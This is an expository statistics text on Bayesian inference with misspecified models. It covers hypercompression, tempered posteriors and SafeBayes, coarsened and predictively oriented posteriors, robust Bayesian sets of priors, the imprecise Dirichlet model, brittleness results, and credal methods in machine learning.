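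The delay with 100 inputs in these experiments suggests that a learner with infinitely many possible inputs might never recover, but no simulation can test this. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that permanent failure is possible in a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their data were "evilly chosen", and the effects were smaller when the easy points were near zero instead of exactly at zero.

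In the longer 2014 version, a prior from the regression literature worked quite well until Grünwald and van Ommen increased the share of easy points, and then it failed badly too. Several non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. The experiments therefore don't show that giving up priors would have avoided the trouble.

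### Hypercompression

The results seem to conflict with the log-loss bound from the previous section, which guarantees that a Bayesian predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in the class. For a single linear model with noise variance σ², the expected log loss is

(expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

A model whose log loss is close to the best in the class therefore also has a squared error close to the best. But the learner predicts with an average of many models, and the average may be unlike any of them.

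A mixture of wrong hypotheses can predict better than any of them alone. If a coin is fair, the hypotheses that it lands heads with probability 0.2 and with probability 0.8 each have an expected log loss of about 0.92 per toss. A learner that gives each hypothesis a probability of one half predicts heads with the true probability, 0.5, so its expected log loss is about 0.69, the lowest possible.

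Something similar happened in the regression. Each linear model assumes constant noise, but the learner is also unsure of the coefficients. This uncertainty doesn't affect the prediction when all the inputs are 0, but affects it greatly when they are far from 0. The averaged prediction is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere, much like the true noise. Averaging over models with many uncertain coefficients can thus approximate uneven noise, which the best single model cannot do.

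The mixture's lower log loss at the easy points more than made up for its wrong predictions of the mean elsewhere. Over roughly the first 100 data points, its total log loss was lower than that of the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log loss measures how many bits it would take to store the data using a code based on the predictions. Meanwhile, most of the posterior probability was on models that predicted badly by themselves.

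None of this contradicts the log-loss bound, which limits how much worse the mixture can do than the best model, but not how much better. With continuous parameters, the excess loss it allows grows slowly with the sample size n, here as about 3 ln n plus a constant, and the mixture stayed well within that limit. The bound doesn't apply to squared error or require the posterior to concentrate on good models.

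Hypercompression is also a strong sign that a model is wrong. Suppose nature draws a hypothesis from the learner's prior and then draws the data from that hypothesis. The probability the mixture assigns to the data, divided by the probability the hypothesis assigns to it, has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the mixture beats the drawn hypothesis by K or more units of log loss is therefore at most e^(−K). In one of the runs, the mixture was about 30 units ahead of the best model after about 90 data points. If the learner's assumptions had been correct, the probability of such a lead would have been below one in ten trillion.

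The phenomenon cannot occur if the class already contains every mixture of its members, because the average is then itself a member. For this regression, that would mean allowing the noise to follow any mixture of bell curves, which is hardly practical. A forecaster who cares only about log loss has no reason to change anything, since the ordinary Bayesian mixture does well by that measure. Someone who wants accurate predictions of the mean does have a reason. (Grünwald and van Ommen's own remedy, SafeBayes, reduces the weight of the likelihood and is a subject of the next section.)

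### Acting with a wrong prior or model

When a learner acts, its errors also affect what it observes. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) studied a mild form of this problem, in which only the prior is wrong. Their motivating example is a news site that has only a few chances to recommend articles before a new visitor leaves. The long-run guarantees in the previous section help little here, because the learner may not have time to correct a poor prior.

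In their bandit setting, nature draws the average reward of every action from a distribution P, and these averages stay fixed for H rounds. The learner uses Thompson sampling, described in the previous section, but with a prior P′ instead of P. Let ε be the total variation distance between P and P′, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Let B be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. The expected total reward with the wrong prior then differs from the expected total with the right one by at most

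2H²εB.

The proof compares the two learners round by round. Averaged over possible histories, their posteriors differ by at most 2ε in any round, so the probability that their choices first diverge in that round is at most 2ε. Over H rounds, the probability that they ever diverge is at most 2Hε. A divergence causes a loss of at most B per round, or HB in all. Multiplying this loss by the probability of divergence gives the bound, 2H²Bε.

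Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that B is at most 1, and ε is 0.01. Over 10 rounds, using the wrong prior reduces the total reward by at most 2, out of a possible 10. Over 50 rounds, the bound is 50, the most any learner could lose, so the bound is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the dependence on H² is unavoidable in the worst case. With many more actions than rounds and a small enough ε, some pairs of priors give a loss of about H²ε/2.

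The result assumes that the learner knows how rewards vary around their means, and that those means do not change during the run. The bound applies only to average performance over environments drawn from P. If the learner's prior omits environments that occur 1% of the time, ε is at least 0.01, and the learner might do very badly in each of them while still satisfying the bound. The guarantee also depends on the algorithm. A tiny change in the prior could completely change the behaviour of a learner that always chose a particular action if its prior gave any probability to that action being best.

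A learner that faces many similar short tasks can estimate the prior from earlier tasks. In a simulation with six actions and ten rounds per task, such learners soon did better than Thompson sampling with a fixed wrong prior. After 5,000 tasks of exploration, a learner that had also estimated the correlations between actions did about as well as one given the correct prior. Learners that ignored the correlations levelled off at a lower reward.

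Small changes to the whole model can do much more harm than small changes to the prior over environments alone. According to *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2013), for any parametric Bayesian model there is another model arbitrarily close to it that leads to the opposite conclusion, however much data there is. A later section discusses this result.

A false model of the rewards can also prevent a learner from ever settling on an action. Suppose slot machine A pays out 20% of the time and machine B 90% of the time. The learner considers two hypotheses: that A pays out 70% of the time and B 60%, or that A pays out 30% and B 40%. Playing A produces evidence for the hypothesis on which B is better, and playing B produces evidence for the hypothesis on which A is better. The posterior therefore cannot concentrate on either hypothesis, and a Bayesian learner that maximizes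 its expected reward in each round switches between the machines forever. In the long run it plays A about 39% of the time and wins about 63% of its rounds, although playing only B would win 90%. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that many earlier analyses assumed that the agent's action converges, which sometimes does not happen.

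### The alternating bits

In the running example, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, actions don't affect the data, but a false model can still do worse than random guessing. Consider a Bayesian who assumes that the bits are independent tosses of one coin and has a uniform prior on its bias. After n bits, k of them ones, this learner assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. It predicts the more likely value and guesses at random if the two are equally likely.

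Before every odd round, the learner has seen equally many zeros and ones, so it guesses at random and is right half the time. Before every even round, it has seen one more 0 than 1, so it predicts 0 and is wrong, because the bit is 1. It therefore scores an average of 1/4 per round, or about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. Guessing at random in every round or always predicting 0 would score about 5,000. The Bayesian in the previous section whose class contained the alternating pattern scores at least 9,998.

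The posterior meanwhile concentrates around a bias of one half, as it did for the analyst in the previous section. After 10,000 bits, the learner's total log loss is about 4.4 more than the fair coin's total of 6,931, so by that measure it has almost matched the best hypothesis in its class. It predicts badly because it acts on tiny differences in probability that always favor the wrong bit. If it instead predicted 1 at random, with the probability it gives to a 1, it would be right about half the time.

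## Keeping one posterior but trusting the likelihood less

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy keeps the false model and its prior but reduces the influence of the data. It uses the tempered posterior,

P_η(h | data) ∝ P(h) × P(data | h)^η,

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the exponent η is the learning rate. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never moves from its prior.

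Tempering acts as a discount on the sample size. Suppose a learner has a uniform prior on a coin's bias θ and sees k heads in n tosses. The likelihood is θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). Raising it to the power η gives the likelihood of ηk heads in ηn tosses, so the probability of heads on the next toss becomes

(ηk + 1)/(ηn + 2).

With η = 1/4, for example, 60 heads in 100 tosses count as 15 heads in 25. The learner's probability of heads falls only from 0.598 to 0.593, but the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.048 to 0.093.

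This discount can correct credible intervals that are too narrow. In the previous section, an analyst assumed a measurement variance of 1 when the true variance was 4, and the 95% intervals contained the true mean in only 67% of samples. With η = 1/4, the posterior variance is four times as large, which raises coverage to 95%. If the true variance were 1/4, the right exponent would be 4, so the analyst would have to trust the likelihood more. With several parameters, a single exponent may not be enough, because the widths of their intervals may be wrong by different factors.

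A fixed η only delays certainty. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only biases of 0.3 and 0.8, with equal prior probability. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the ordinary posterior odds in favour of 0.3 are about 800,000 to 1. With η = 0.1 the odds are about 4 to 1, but they reach 800,000 to 1 after 500 heads and 500 tails.

A tempered posterior is also an ordinary posterior from a different prior. *Interpreting Generalized Bayesian Inference by Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Rodemann, Augustin and de Heide) rearranges P(h) × L^η as L × [P(h) × L^(η−1)], where L is the likelihood, and treats the bracket as the prior. For η below 1, this prior favours hypotheses that fit the data badly. It depends on the data, so it can't express a belief held in advance, and the coherence arguments for Bayes' rule don't support it. In the example above with 60 heads, it grows so fast as the probability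 of heads approaches 0 or 1 that its integral is infinite. The paper uses this prior to diagnose which hypotheses kept the ordinary posterior from concentrating. It also relates the range of η between 0 and 1 to a credal set of posteriors.

### Why a small exponent can restore concentration

Let T be the true distribution, P_θ a hypothesis and P_θ* the hypothesis closest to T in KL divergence. Wu and Martin explain Grünwald and van Ommen's argument by means of an imaginary model with the distributions

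Q_θ(x) = T(x) × (P_θ(x)/P_θ*(x))^η.

If η is small enough, each Q_θ sums to at most 1 over all x. The imaginary model also contains the truth, because Q_θ* equals T. When a learner applies Bayes' rule to this model, T(x) and P_θ*(x) cancel because they are the same for every θ, and the result is the tempered posterior of the original model. The learner would need to know T to write down the imaginary model, but can compute the tempered posterior without knowing it.

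Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the only hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8, of which 0.8 is closer. With η ≈ 0.29, each toss changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4. A learner comparing 0.4 with 0.6 would change its odds by the same factor, and its problem is realizable because 0.6 is the true probability.

With η = 1, the likelihood ratio of 0.2 to 0.8 usually shrinks, but its expected value grows by 75% per toss because of rare samples with many tails. In a class with many bad hypotheses, some are likely to benefit from such luck. At η ≈ 0.29 the expected value of the tempered ratio stays at 1, and at smaller exponents it shrinks. Tempering also slows learning, so after 60 heads and 40 tails the odds in favour of 0.8 are about 3,300 to 1 at η ≈ 0.29, compared with a trillion to 1 at η = 1.

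### SafeBayes

The right exponent depends on the unknown truth, so a learner must estimate it. Grünwald introduced the SafeBayes algorithm for this purpose in 2012. In the regression experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen had it try 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256. For each value it goes through the data in order:

1. It computes the tempered posterior from the observations before the current one.
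2. It computes the log loss that each hypothesis incurs on the current observation, and averages these losses using the posterior weights.
3. It adds the average to a running total for that η.

SafeBayes then picks the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie. This requires computing 2,500 posteriors for 100 observations.

Step 2 measures the expected loss of a learner that predicts with a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior. A Bayesian would instead measure the loss of the averaged prediction, but that criterion tends to select an η close to 1 because it rewards hypercompression. A single drawn hypothesis can never beat the best one in the class on average over the true distribution, so a low total indicates that most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that predict well by themselves.

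Grünwald proved that, under two conditions, the average of all the posteriors the learner has held so far concentrates, with probability one, on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. The probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same observation must differ by at most a fixed factor, and the prior must put enough weight near the best hypothesis. Linear regression with Gaussian noise violates the first condition, so the theorem does not cover the experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen expect that a better proof could drop that condition, and suspect that the averaging is also unnecessary.

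SafeBayes still performed well in the experiments. On most runs with uneven noise, it chose an η near 0.4. It soon settled on the model with the four relevant inputs, and raising the number of candidate inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many data points as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the points are identical. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

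In further experiments with a single model containing all 50 inputs, choosing η by maximizing the Bayesian probability of the data failed badly. In another test, leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others, worked well with squared error but very badly with log loss. SafeBayes beat ordinary Bayes even when the 50-input model was correct, apparently because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied.

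### Replacing the likelihood or loosening the data

SafeBayes still learns from log loss, which may not suit the task. In 2016 Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed the more general update

P_η(h | data) ∝ P(h) × exp(−η Σ ℓ(h, x_i)),

where ℓ(h, x_i) is any loss that hypothesis h incurs on observation x_i. Log loss gives the tempered posterior. They argued for this form partly on grounds of coherence: for a fixed η, a learner gets the same result whether it processes the data all at once or in batches. The learning rate is unavoidable here because a loss has no natural scale. As Wu and Martin note, multiplying it by a constant leaves the best hypothesis unchanged, although it alters the posterior.

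This update can solve the coin problem from the previous section. The coin lands heads 55% of the time, but the learner predicts tails because a heads probability of 0.3 has a lower expected log loss than one of 0.8. If the loss is instead 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.3 by e^η and each tail divides them by e^η. The learner comes to favour 0.8, so it predicts heads and is right 55% of the time. Ordinary tempering would not help, because it preserves the ranking by log loss.

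In 2019, Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson gave a different reason for tempering. Bayes' rule conditions on the model producing exactly the observed data, which is too strict if the model is only approximately right. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the model producing a data set whose distribution is within some distance R of the observed data's distribution. In principle, one could sample from this posterior by drawing a hypothesis from the prior, simulating data from it, and keeping the hypothesis if the simulated data are close enough to the observed data.

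A shortcut makes the simulation unnecessary. If the distance is KL divergence and R has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with

η = α/(α + n).

The n observations then count as only αn/(α + n), which is always less than α. With α = 100, a hundred tosses count as 50 and ten thousand count as 99, so the posterior standard deviation for a fair coin's bias never falls much below 0.05. The learner must choose α by judging how wrong the model may be. A value of 100 allows for a typical KL divergence of 0.01, about that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. Because the exponent falls as data accumulate, the learner has to reweight old observations and loses the coherence of Bissiri and colleagues' update. The same happens if the learner keeps re-estimating η with SafeBayes.

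### Comparing ways to choose η

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods for choosing η. Holmes and Walker set η so that the learner expects to gain as much information from an observation as it would if the model were true. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker match the spread of the posterior to that of a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the data. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin resample the data many times and adjust η until about 95% of the resulting credible regions contain the original estimate.

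In the hardest regression test, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.01 to 1 as one of the inputs increased. A second test estimated the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients tend to notice. It used a logistic model, which assumes a particular S-shaped curve for the probability that a patient reports a benefit, but the true curve had a very different shape. The last test dropped the curve and used a loss-based posterior, where the loss was the number of patients each threshold misclassified. The table shows how often nominal 95% credible regions contained the target.

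| Method | Regression, n = 100 | Regression, n = 400 | Logistic model, n = 400 | Loss-based, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 24% | 96% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 29% | 62% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 23% | not tested |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 24% | not tested |

Lyddon and colleagues' method did worst in the regression because it set η to 2.45 on average at n = 100, which made the regions narrower. But in a simpler test with a misspecified variance, their method and Syring and Martin's both kept 95% coverage, while the other two fell below it. All four did well when the misspecification was mild. Syring and Martin's method was the most reliable overall, as expected of a method designed for coverage, but it has not been proved valid.

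With the logistic model, coverage fell from about 74% at n = 100 to between 23% and 29% at n = 400. The extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. Tempering widens a posterior but barely moves its centre, so a modest change in η could not help. Changing the loss helped, but the intervals that achieved 96% coverage were nearly three times as long as the logistic model's.

### Scoring the averaged prediction

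All these posteriors, except the coarsened one, concentrate on the best single hypothesis when there is one and η stays fixed. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, aim for the best average of hypotheses instead. They start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over hypotheses that minimizes

(average log loss of hypotheses drawn from Q) + D(Q‖prior)/n,

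where the log loss is per observation. The predictively oriented posterior minimizes

(log loss of the averaged prediction) + D(Q‖prior)/λ,

with λ growing roughly as √n. Other measures of predictive accuracy can replace log loss.

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a learner with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8 now gives them weights approaching 1/3 and 2/3. Its probability of heads therefore approaches the true value, 0.6, whereas the ordinary and tempered posteriors both concentrate on the 0.8 hypothesis and lead to a probability of 0.8. The weights now reflect how much each hypothesis contributes to good predictions, rather than how likely it is to be true.

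McLatchie and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions and with enough data, this posterior predicts strictly better than the ordinary one whenever some average of the hypotheses predicts better than any single one. If the model is correct, it loses at most a term of order log n/√n. Its stated probabilities become accurate if some average equals the truth, but generally not otherwise. The update is not coherent, because the learner cannot compute the next posterior from the current one and the new observation alone.

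This approach encourages the learner to use an average of hypotheses that is unlike any one of them. SafeBayes tries to prevent this by scoring hypotheses one at a time, so that averaging them cannot improve the learner's score. Such an average may suit someone who wants a good probability forecast, but in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression it came with poor predictions of the mean. The choice between this approach and SafeBayes therefore depends on the task.

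Computing the new posterior is difficult because its density has no explicit formula. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) approximates it using m copies of the model's parameters. Under log loss, the approximation is again a tempered posterior, with exponent mλ/n, but for a larger model class made up of equal mixtures of the m copies. With 10,000 observations, λ = 100 and 20 copies, the exponent is 0.2. Standard software can sample from this posterior, and the bound on the extra prediction error shrinks as 1/m.

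### What tempering cannot supply

None of this helps the coin model with the alternating bits 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The learner still guesses at random in odd rounds. Before each even round, when it has seen one more 0 than 1, its probability of a 1 is

1/2 − η/(2(ηn + 2)),

where n is the number of bits seen so far. This is below one half for every positive η, so the learner predicts 0 and is wrong. Its average stays at 1/4 whether η is 1 or 1/256, and also if η falls with n as in the coarsened posterior. A predictively oriented posterior with the same prior does no better, because an average of coins gives the same prediction for the next bit as a single coin. The learner would need a hypothesis that distinguishes odd from even rounds, and no reweighting of coins provides one.

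The theorems for SafeBayes and for predictively oriented posteriors apply to data drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so they don't guarantee a minimum reward against an adversary. An opponent who knew the coin learner's rule, but could not foresee its random guesses, would choose an alternating sequence like this one. Guessing at random in every round would guarantee an expected average reward of one half against the same opponent. The loss-based update has worst-case regret bounds if the learner randomizes its predictions and sets η to about 1/√n, but these bounds compare the learner only with the strategies on its list.

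## Using a set of priors instead of one

Tempering changes how much weight the data get relative to the prior, but the analyst still has to choose the prior. In the 1980s the statistician James Berger recommended repeating an analysis with every prior that fits what the analyst knows and reporting the whole range of answers, an approach called robust Bayesian analysis. If the range is narrow, the choice among these priors makes little difference. A wide range means the data have not settled the question, and reporting only a single number from the middle would hide this.

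Used this way, the set is a check on a single analysis. The analyst assumes that a correct prior exists in principle and that she lacks only the time or skill to work it out. The statistician Peter Walley called this assumption the dogma of ideal precision and rejected it. In his theory of imprecise probability, and in the philosopher Isaac Levi's earlier one, a set of probabilities can be a complete description of a person's beliefs. In these theories, someone who knows almost nothing about an urn has no exact probability for drawing a red ball, even one she has yet to work out.

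Walley stated his theory in terms of prices. The lower expectation of a bet is the highest price a person would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which she would sell it. If she would pay at most $30 for a bet on red and sell it for no less than $70, Walley considers these two prices a complete and coherent statement of her belief.

### Updating a set

The natural way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one and keep all the posteriors. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 80% of the time, and the learner's prior probability that the rate is 80% may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. One head moves the ends of this interval to about 0.35 and 0.83, and ten heads in a row move them to about 0.973 and 0.997. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% rate by 1.6 under every prior, so the highest odds remain nine times the lowest, but both probabilities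 approach 1 as the run of heads continues.

Walley derived the same result from prices. Let f be the payoff of a bet and B an event that the learner may observe. His generalized Bayes rule defines the lower expectation of f given B as the number μ that solves

lower expectation of 1_B × (f − μ) = 0,

where 1_B is 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise. The expression describes a deal to buy f at price μ, with the deal called off if B does not happen. The solution is the highest price at which the deal is still acceptable. In the coin example, f pays 1 if the 80% hypothesis is true and B is a head on the first toss. The worst prior for the buyer is 0.25, so μ solves 0.25 × 0.8 × (1 − μ) = 0.75 × 0.5 × μ, which again gives 0.35.

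The rule has a unique solution only if the lower probability of B is above zero. Otherwise many prices solve the equation, and the learner needs a further convention. A common one is to update only the priors that assign B a positive probability.

### Contaminating a base prior

An analyst who has a prior she mostly trusts can build a set around it. The ε-contamination class contains every prior of the form

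(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × Q,

where Q may be any distribution over the hypotheses. With ε = 0.1, she allows that a tenth of her prior probability might belong somewhere else entirely.

The bounds on the posterior probability of an event A follow directly. Let m be the probability of the data under the base prior and p the posterior probability of A under that prior. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | data) = ((1 − ε)mp + εa) / ((1 − ε)m + ε(a + b)),

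where a is the probability of the data that Q contributes through hypotheses in A, and b the part it contributes through the others. The fraction rises with a and falls with b. It is therefore largest when Q puts everything on the hypothesis in A that fits the data best. If that hypothesis has likelihood L_in, then

upper probability = ((1 − ε)mp + εL_in) / ((1 − ε)m + εL_in).

It is smallest when Q puts everything on the best-fitting hypothesis outside A, with likelihood L_out:

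lower probability = (1 − ε)mp / ((1 − ε)m + εL_out).

If the base prior on a coin's bias is uniform, 7 of 10 tosses land heads, and the event is that the coin favours heads, then m is 1/1320 and p is 0.887. The best-fitting bias above one half is 0.7, with likelihood 0.00222, and the best-fitting bias at or below one half is 0.5, with likelihood 0.00098. With ε = 0.1, the posterior probability that the coin favours heads lies between 0.776 and 0.915.

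If someone should act only when this probability exceeds 0.8, the two interpretations of the set lead to different advice. Under Berger's interpretation, the decision depends on details of the prior that the analyst has not worked out, so she should think harder about the prior or collect more data. Under Walley's, there may be no further details to work out. The analyst's beliefs do not settle the choice, so she needs a rule such as maximin to make it.

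With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both bounds are practically 1. But more data do not always help. The lower posterior probability that the bias lies in the base prior's own 95% credible interval, roughly 0.67 to 0.73, is 0.66. With 700,000 heads in a million tosses, the lower probability for the corresponding, much narrower interval is 0.06. The class allows a Q that no one would propose before seeing the data, with all its weight on a bias just outside the interval, where the likelihood is about 15% of its maximum. The uniform prior spreads its weight so thinly that this single point comes to dominate the posterior.

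### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley proposed a more restrained set in 1996 for data that consist of counts. A common kind of prior for a coin, the beta distribution, acts like s imaginary tosses of which a share t were successes. After n successes in N real tosses, the probability of success on the next one is (n + st)/(N + s). The imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and includes every t between 0 and 1. Letting t approach these limits gives the bounds

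n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

Before any data, the interval runs from 0 to 1. With s = 2, 7 successes in 10 trials give an interval from 0.583 to 0.750, and 700 in 1,000 give one from 0.699 to 0.701. After N trials, the width is s/(N + s), regardless of how many succeed.

The same formula applies to more than two outcomes, with a Dirichlet distribution in place of the beta. Its bounds do not depend on how finely the learner divides up the outcomes. After 7 red balls in 10 draws, a uniform prior gives a probability of 8/12 that the next ball is red if the categories are "red" and "other", but 8/13 if they are "red", "black" and "green". The formula gives an interval from 0.583 to 0.750 in both cases. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) extends the approach to the expected value of any bounded function of a measurement, where the bounds also converge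 to a value that depends only on the data.

The learner still has to choose s. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, as *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) notes, but this may be too low when an outcome is rare. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) considers failures that disable several components of a system at once, for which records are short and some counts are zero. It concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast from zero counts. If a type of failure is absent from 18 recorded events, its upper probability falls to 2/20, or 10%. An engineer who thinks such failures are rare but possible might not want to lower the bound so quickly.

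### When the bounds close and when they don't

One way to express complete ignorance is to admit every prior. Walley proved that this is the only coherent way to satisfy two principles about ignorance, but *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) points out that it is useless in practice because the posterior bounds stay at 0 and 1. For example, one of the priors puts all its probability on a coin having a 0.01 chance of heads, and no run of heads will change that. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids the problem by excluding priors that put all their probability on a single value, though its initial bounds on the probability of heads on the next toss are still 0 and 1.

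That compromise can fail when the learner observes outcomes only through an imperfect measurement. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) gives conditions under which predictions then stay completely imprecise after any amount of data. For example, a sensor might misreport 1% of coin tosses. As t approaches 0, the prior concentrates near a bias of 0. If the learner observed tosses perfectly, a single head would have zero likelihood at that bias and would move the posterior away from it. With the sensor, every reported head might be an error, so the likelihood at 0 is tiny but positive. However many heads the sensor reports, some prior in the set is concentrated close enough to 0 to outweigh them. The lower probability of heads therefore stays at 0, and by the same argument the upper probability stays at 1. Restricting t to between 0.1 and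 0.9 restores learning, but the learner then no longer starts from ignorance.

Other intervals stay wide because the data carry no information about part of the question. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people, 480 answer yes, 320 answer no and 200 do not reply. If the priors allow any share of yes among the 200, the share among all 1,000 lies between 48% and 68%. A larger survey with the same response rate will not narrow this range. The width is informative here, because a single prior would give a precise answer that depends on an assumption the survey cannot test.

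The bounds may also converge on a wrong answer. In the earlier example, the coin was fair but the learner considered only biases of 0.3 and 0.8. If the prior probability of 0.3 ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, every posterior puts nearly all its probability on 0.3 after 500 heads and 500 tails. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives a continuous example. If a learner assumes that its data follow a bell curve, its posterior converges on the true mean and standard deviation even when the assumption is false. But the true probability of a result at least six standard deviations from the mean could be 14 million times what the bell curve implies. That extreme case would soon show up in the data, though somewhat heavier tails might not. Varying the prior while keeping the same likelihood does not reveal either error.

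### Brittleness

The learner can also vary the likelihood. Owhadi and colleagues proved that if it does so too freely, the range of posterior answers may be as wide as if there were no data.

The argument starts from an ordinary model with a prior on its parameters. An analyst may replace each hypothesis's distribution with any other within a distance α, and records each observation to within some precision δ. The first theorem holds whether distance is measured by total variation, which an earlier section used to compare priors, or by the Prokhorov metric. The Prokhorov metric also treats two distributions as close if moving probability a short way nearly turns one into the other, as when every reading is slightly off.

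The theorem states that for most parametric models and any α, however small, a small enough δ makes the range of posterior values at least as wide as the range the prior allowed. If the prior allows a mean anywhere between 0 and 1, some model within α gives a posterior mean close to 0, and another gives one close to 1. This holds for any number of observations, whatever their values.

The proof removes nearly all the probability from a narrow interval in most of the model's distributions. In Owhadi and colleagues' example, the model describes an observation between 0 and 1 and has a parameter θ with a uniform prior. It puts most of its probability near 1 when θ is near 1, and near 0 when θ is near 0. After a single observation at 0.5, the posterior mean of θ is one half. The altered model divides the density in a tiny interval around 0.5 by a billion, unless θ is at least 0.999. The two models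 are almost identical, but the observation falls in that interval. Almost all the posterior probability in the altered model is therefore on θ ≥ 0.999, and the posterior mean is close to 1.

A second theorem drops the base model. The analyst specifies only the distribution of finitely many features of the unknown distribution, such as its first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on), and admits every prior that agrees with them. Under weak conditions, the posterior range is then the entire range of possible values. For the mean of a variable between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior on the possible moments and one observation, the upper bound on the posterior mean is at least

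1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)),

although the prior mean is one half. With one moment and δ equal to a billionth, this is 0.99. With five moments the formula gives a number below zero at the same precision, so it guarantees nothing unless the measurements are far finer still.

These results do not apply to all models. Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In their example, a bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random is tossed ten times and lands heads every time, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.91. Small errors in the assumed number of coins, or in the assumed fairness of the fair ones, hardly change this probability.

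Rounding the data also helps, because the theorem requires δ to be small compared with α. If every hypothesis gives each rounded value a probability of at least 1%, changing a hypothesis by 0.0001 in total variation changes the likelihood of any one observation by at most 1%. These changes can still compound over many observations.

One objection is that the bad models depend on the data, since nobody could know where to put the gap before seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out all robust Bayesian analysis. They describe brittleness as an extreme case of dilation, in which an update widens the range of probabilities. A later section discusses dilation.

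Critics may also object that the bad models fit badly. The altered model above gives the observation a probability several hundred thousand times lower than the original does, so anyone comparing the two would discard it. Owhadi and colleagues therefore considered what happens if all admissible distributions must give the data roughly the same probability, to within a factor α above or below a reference value. They asked for the probability that a variable exceeds 3/4 when its mean is 3/8 on average over the prior. The prior upper bound is 1/2, and for very precise data the posterior upper bound is

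1/(1 + 1/α²).

The bound stays at 1/2 with α = 1, but then every distribution explains the data equally well, so nothing can be learned from them. It is 0.8 with α = 2 and 0.99 with α = 10. If the factor γ applies to each of n observations separately, the bound becomes 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). A tolerance of 10% per observation (γ = 1.1) then gives 0.87 after ten observations and more than 0.999 after fifty. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because a learner can learn from data only if hypotheses differ in how well they explain them, and the worst prior exploits those differences.

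This argument is strong against an analyst who allows every distribution close to a model in total variation and hopes for a narrow range of answers, but it does not show that any particular posterior is wrong. The choice of prior can also matter for typical random data. Owhadi and colleagues found that if the true distribution is outside the model class, moving a tiny share of the prior onto it can change where the posterior eventually converges. This sensitivity is welcome, since the small change makes the problem realizable. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior from the previous section suggests another defence. It requires only that simulated data resemble the observed data overall, and removing a small part of a distribution barely affects that resemblance.

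### Credal methods in supervised learning

Machine-learning researchers have applied sets of probabilities to prediction from labelled examples, including early work on decision trees and more recent work on neural networks. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) describes trees built on intervals like those of the imprecise Dirichlet model, and others built on an alternative by Frank Coolen and Thomas Augustin that needs no prior.

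Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, train Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one value for each. Their method has four steps:

1. The user picks several priors and several likelihoods, usually two to five of each. The likelihoods may correspond to different network architectures.
2. The program computes an approximate posterior for every pair.
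3. For a new input, each posterior gives a predictive distribution, and the credal set contains these distributions and all their mixtures.
4. The program outputs a region that has a probability of at least, say, 90% under every distribution in the set. It forms this region by joining the 90% regions of the individual networks.

The method also separates uncertainty due to chance in the process that generates the data (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge (epistemic). Caprio and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the lowest entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) in the credal set, and epistemic uncertainty by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy.

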